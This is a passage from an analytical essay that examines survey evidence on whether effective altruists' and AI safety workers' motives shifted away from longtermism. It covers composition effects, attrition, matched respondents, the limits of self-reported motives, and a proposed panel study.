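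Staff also rarely face the choice in their own careers. MacAskill recalled that about a decade ago, almost the only places to work on AI takeover were MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Better-futures work was still very neglected in 2025, so a young researcher who cared mainly about the far future might well have worked in alignment with colleagues who cared mainly about their families. A survey could avoid this problem by asking staff to divide an imaginary budget between a project that protects only people alive today and one that, like the shelter, benefits almost entirely later generations.

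## Did individuals change their minds, or did different people join?

Two surveys of different people can show that a group's average has changed, but not why. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people in a field gave the far future as their main reason for working on AI in 2021, and that 80 of 200 did so in 2026. The share has fallen from 60% to 40%, and at least three invented histories would produce that fall:

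| What happened | Everyone in 2021 | Veterans in 2026 | Newcomers in 2026 | Everyone in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans changed their minds | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Different people joined | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Longtermists left | 60 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 60 of 150 | 80 of 200 |

Asking people when they joined would identify the case in which different people joined, because veterans and newcomers disagree only in that case. It would not distinguish the other two cases, because 40% of the remaining veterans cite the far future in both. That would require the same individuals' answers from 2021.

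Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that climate change had overtaken AI as a top priority, but it could not establish whether the survey had reached a different selection of EAs, veterans had changed their preferences, or the movement had recruited more people worried about the climate. *EA Survey 2020* gives a similar warning about its trends.

### How much can the mix of respondents explain?

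Rising engagement is the most obvious possible explanation, because highly engaged EAs favour AI and their share of respondents grew from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents and 26% of the others gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, which makes 37.6% overall (0.55 × 47% + 0.45 × 26%). With the 2019 mix of engagement, the total would have been about 35.2% (0.44 × 47% + 0.56 × 26%).

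The change in engagement over three years added only 2.4 percentage points to the longtermist share and lowered the share who put only a neartermist cause at the top from about 23% to 21%. Together, these changes widened the longtermist lead from 12 points to nearly 17. That matters for deciding which side is ahead, but it is small compared with the long-run rise in concern about AI.

The growth in the share of highly engaged respondents can explain only part of the rise in AI's ratings. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of respondents who called AI a top or near-top priority rose by at least 21 points, while the highly engaged share rose from 44% to roughly 57%. Even if every highly engaged EA had prioritized AI and nobody else had, this change would have raised AI's share by only about 13 points.

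AI's ratings also rose among both highly engaged and less engaged respondents between 2019 and 2022, according to *EA Survey*. Movement between the two groups, for example when people take a job at an EA organisation, is unlikely to have caused both increases. Someone who becomes highly engaged will often rate AI higher than the group they leave but lower than the group they join, so their move would lower the average in both.

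Changes in respondents' age and gender should have reduced support for AI as a cause. Older respondents leaned more towards neartermist causes in 2022, and the median age rose from 25 in 2014 to 31 in 2024. Men favour AI more than women do, and their share of respondents fell from 74% in 2015 to 69% in 2024.

When people joined EA predicts surprisingly little about which causes they favour. In 2022, recent joiners rated almost everything except animal welfare higher, but they may have been more generous raters. Dividing a budget is a better test, because giving more to one cause means giving less to another. *EA Survey 2024*, by Pedersen and Moss, analysed how respondents divided EA's resources and found that engagement was the only strong predictor. Year of joining had no substantial relationship with the amount people gave to longtermist causes, after accounting for engagement, age and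 other characteristics.

This is evidence against the idea that a less longtermist generation has replaced an older one within EA. It is much weaker evidence about AI safety as a whole, because these data don't include safety workers with no interest in EA, who are the most likely to have changed the field's average.

### People who changed cause

The most direct evidence about individuals comes from the 184 people who answered both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) matched their answers using encrypted email addresses. Of these people, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 lowered it from that level. If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 100,000 tries.

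Global poverty became a somewhat lower priority among the same people, with 17 dropping it from the top two ratings and 9 moving it into them. The decline was larger for the top rating alone, as 35 people stopped calling poverty the top priority and 11 started to. Far-future causes other than AI had a net gain of 14 people. That fits a growing interest in existential risk or the long term in general better than it fits a fear of AI alone.

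These 184 people changed their minds about causes, regardless of who else joined or left the movement. But they were unusual in staying interested enough to answer twice, and they answered well before anyone proposed the new pitch. We therefore can't tell from Hurford and Barnett's results whether anyone stopped being a longtermist after 2022.

In 2017, EAs who had joined by 2013 were about evenly split on whether AI deserved one of the top two ratings, while later joiners were less favourable. The early joiners might have been keener on AI from the start, so without the matched answers this gap could easily have been misread as evidence that time in the movement makes people worry about AI. Hurford and Barnett found a similar difference in intake for global poverty, which newcomers supported less than veterans in 2015 and more than veterans in 2017.

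In 2019 the survey's organisers asked respondents whether they had prioritized a different cause when they first became involved in EA. Of the 1,944 people who answered, 42% said they had. Of those, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change.

About 54% of the people who had changed causes moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risk, or roughly 23% of everyone who answered. The question asked only for the original cause, so Rethink Priorities inferred the new one from the broad area each person chose in the survey's forced-choice question. Someone who had switched from nuclear war to AI would therefore count as moving towards the long-term future, though the large numbers who left poverty as a cause suggest that most had started outside that area.

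Of those who chose the long-term future, 55% had changed cause since joining EA, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. The movement was recruiting many people through poverty and later persuading some of them to care about catastrophes. Highly engaged respondents were more likely to have switched, so changes of mind as people became involved probably explain part of the difference between the two engagement groups.

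People can change cause without changing their values. In 2023, 57% of surveyed EAs thought it at least probable that they would have joined EA even without their preferred causes, which suggests they were attached to something more general. But nearly half of that group chose only "probable", and the question asked people to imagine how they would have behaved years earlier in a hypothetical version of EA. The survey also missed people who had cared about only one cause and left when EA lost interest in it.

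### Who leaves?

In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss found that respondents who preferred longtermist causes to neartermist ones were more satisfied with the EA community (a correlation of 0.25) and more likely to expect to still be involved in three years (0.29). Both relationships remained after they controlled for engagement, age, gender and other differences.

If people act on these expectations, EA will become more longtermist through attrition. Suppose that 380 of 1,000 EAs (38%) favour longtermist causes, and that 70% of those 380 stay for the next five years, compared with 54% of the other 620. Of the 601 people who remain, 266 would favour longtermist causes, or 44%, a rise of six percentage points without anyone changing their mind.

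Average agreement with the long-term-future item nevertheless fell by a tenth of a point between 2022 and 2024. If non-longtermists were leaving faster, their departures would have raised the average, so those who stayed must have become less convinced, or newcomers must have been less longtermist, by enough to outweigh that rise. This is uncertain because people may not have stayed or left as they expected to.

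Some EAs object to the movement's focus on AI. In *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024) invited all 398 respondents, satisfied or not, to explain any dissatisfaction, and 304 did. Of those, 16% (about 49 people, or 12% of the whole sample) gave the focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism as a very important reason. Complaints about leadership (20%), diversity and inclusion (19%) and scandals (18%) were slightly more common. The 22% who complained more broadly about how EA chooses causes include most of the 16%, so the two figures can't be added together.

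Complaints of this kind may not often make people leave. For *Retention in EA*, West, a staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked about 20 people with knowledge of retention, mostly local group organisers, why highly engaged EAs drop out. Eleven mentioned being unable to find a way to contribute, seven mentioned events such as moving house or having a child, and five mentioned burnout or mental health. Only one mentioned disagreement about causes.

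But the two reasons can overlap. If most of the new jobs are in AI safety, an EA who cares about global poverty may find no way to contribute, and a local organiser may never hear about the underlying disagreement. In the 2019 EA Survey, 18% of respondents said their interest in EA had fallen over the past year. The most common reason they gave was being too busy (18%), followed by a mismatch between their preferred causes and the community's (12%).

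All of this evidence comes from people who stayed, or from their guesses about people who left. Rethink Priorities estimated how many had left by comparing the number of people who took an early survey with the number of 2018 respondents who said they had joined by the time of that early survey. This suggested that about 60% remained after four or five years. The estimate may be too high, since some early joiners answered only the later survey, offsetting others who had left.

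Matching email addresses gives much lower figures. Only 27% of the people who gave an address in 2017, and 15% of those who gave one in 2015, could be found in the 2018 survey. Most of the missing 2017 respondents presumably had not quit EA within a year. They may have skipped the survey or used another address.

The people who leave EA are also not a random sample. In *More empirical data on value drift*, Ben Todd concluded that dropout rates among highly engaged EAs are lower than he had thought. Because highly engaged EAs prioritize AI more, the veterans in any later survey will look more concerned about AI than their cohort was when it joined.

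### Can people say why they do their work?

Asking people directly about their motives might avoid these problems, but the answers may be wrong even when everyone is honest. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) opens with examples of such questions, including "Why did you take that job?" It argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices, and that when asked for a reason, they tend to pick whatever cause seems plausible.

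In one of the experiments they reviewed, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound was fake and stayed steady whenever a snake appeared. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sound was not their heart. But when researchers asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no sign of change.

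Another experiment is more relevant to the history of AI safety. The psychologists Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays opposing their own views, while making them feel they had chosen to do so. The writers' opinions moved towards what they had written. But when Bem and McConnell asked the writers what they had thought a week earlier, they described their new opinions as the ones they had held all along.

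Something similar could happen to a longtermist who spends five years telling legislators that AI might kill their children. The longtermist may come to find that argument more compelling than the one about future generations, and then remember always having felt that way. The change in their rhetoric would have led to a change in their motive, but they would deny that either had changed.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people's explanations of their own behavior are often right when the true cause is noticeable and plausible. A researcher who lay awake after reading about extinction and applied for a safety job the next morning can probably say why they applied. Someone who drifted into the field because three friends worked there may sincerely cite the arguments those friends used. When asked why other people stay in EA, West's interviewees mentioned friends and community twice as often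 as moral motivation (12 vs. 6).

Some of what people say about their motives is still worth taking seriously. Many of the influences in these experiments were tricks that participants had no reason to notice, whereas people often spend months weighing up a career and discuss it with others. Other psychologists, notably Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, have defended people's reports of their own thinking as valuable data. The general worry about such reports is strongest when people are asked years after the decision.

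People also adjust their answers to make a good impression, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. For example, more people say they voted than did, and people are usually more willing to admit embarrassing behaviour on a private form than to an interviewer. In AI safety, almost any altruistic reason sounds better than good pay or an interesting problem. A survey that offered only the far future and the present generation as motives would not detect this bias, because both answers are respectable.

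The altruistic reason that sounds best depends on the audience and the year. An applicant to a longtermist fund in 2021 had a reason to mention future generations, while someone introducing themselves to a government official in 2026 has a reason not to. If researchers compared such statements, they would see a shift towards present-day concerns even if nobody's motives had changed. Anonymity reduces the incentive to tailor answers to an audience, so if only the rhetoric changed, anonymous answers should shift less than public ones.

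Some people may have changed how they talk about EA in public without becoming less committed to it. Moss and colleagues asked about changes in behaviour over the previous year. Most changes, such as no longer attending events, were common only among people dissatisfied with EA, but avoiding the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas was also common among satisfied people.

Making a survey anonymous doesn't correct people's memories. If people project their current views onto the past, as Bem and McConnell's essay writers did, too many of today's safety workers will say they entered the field out of concern for the present generation, and it would look as though most of them had never been moved by longtermism. People would also underreport changes of mind, so the true share of EAs who had changed cause by 2019 may be higher than 42%.

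Memory can exaggerate change as well. At the end of 2023, Moss and colleagues asked EAs how satisfied they had been with the community just after FTX collapsed, and compared their answers with those the same people gave at the time. The average rating in 2022 was 7.4 out of 10, but the average remembered rating was 6.9. Respondents may have been thinking of a later low point, after more details had come out, but their memories still gave the wrong starting point. An EA who has heard many colleagues describe moving from malaria nets to AI might likewise remember their own shift as more clear-cut than it was.

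### Following the same people

A panel study, which puts the same questions to the same people every year or two, removes the need to rely on memory. It also allows a researcher to divide any change in a group's average into three parts:

change in the average = change among those who stayed + (newcomers' share of the later group × gap between newcomers and stayers) − (leavers' share of the earlier group × gap between leavers and stayers)

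The gap for newcomers uses the later answers, and the gap for leavers uses the earlier ones. In the invented history where longtermists left, half of the original 100 people went, and 80% of them had cited the far future, compared with 40% of those who stayed. The stayers didn't change their minds, and newcomers gave the same answers as the stayers. Departures therefore account for the whole 20-point fall (0.5 × 40).

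Satisfaction with EA shows why this distinction matters. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, average satisfaction fell by 0.22 points on the ten-point scale among all respondents, but by 0.41 among people whom Moss and colleagues could match across both surveys. The matched group was small, and its true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.86 points, but the comparison suggests that a change in who answered may have hidden about half of the fall.

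Rethink Priorities also matched several hundred people between the 2022 and 2024 EA Surveys to study their politics. The share of respondents who described themselves as left-wing had fallen, and one commenter suspected that leftists had quit the movement over its scandals. Of the 228 matched respondents who were left-wing in 2022, 27% called themselves centre-left in 2024. Left-wing people were only slightly more likely than centre-left people to be missing from the later data (77% vs. 73%). Much of the fall therefore seems to come from individuals changing how they described themselves.

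Rethink Priorities could do the same analysis for longtermism, because both surveys included the long-term-future item, but it doesn't appear to have published one. The analysis would show how many EAs became more or less longtermist in those two years, and whether people who took only the first survey were less longtermist than those who took both.

There appears to be no comparable published panel of AI safety workers. A good one would ask people for their estimate of the risk from AI, their moral views, and their reasons for doing the work, because someone whose estimate rises can change their reasons without changing their view of the far future.

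Training programmes would be a convenient place to start, since many already ask applicants why they want to enter the field. The organisers could ask again two and five years later, including people who had left for other work. They would need to collect the first answers anonymously, after deciding whom to admit, because applicants have an incentive to give the motive they think the organisers want to hear.
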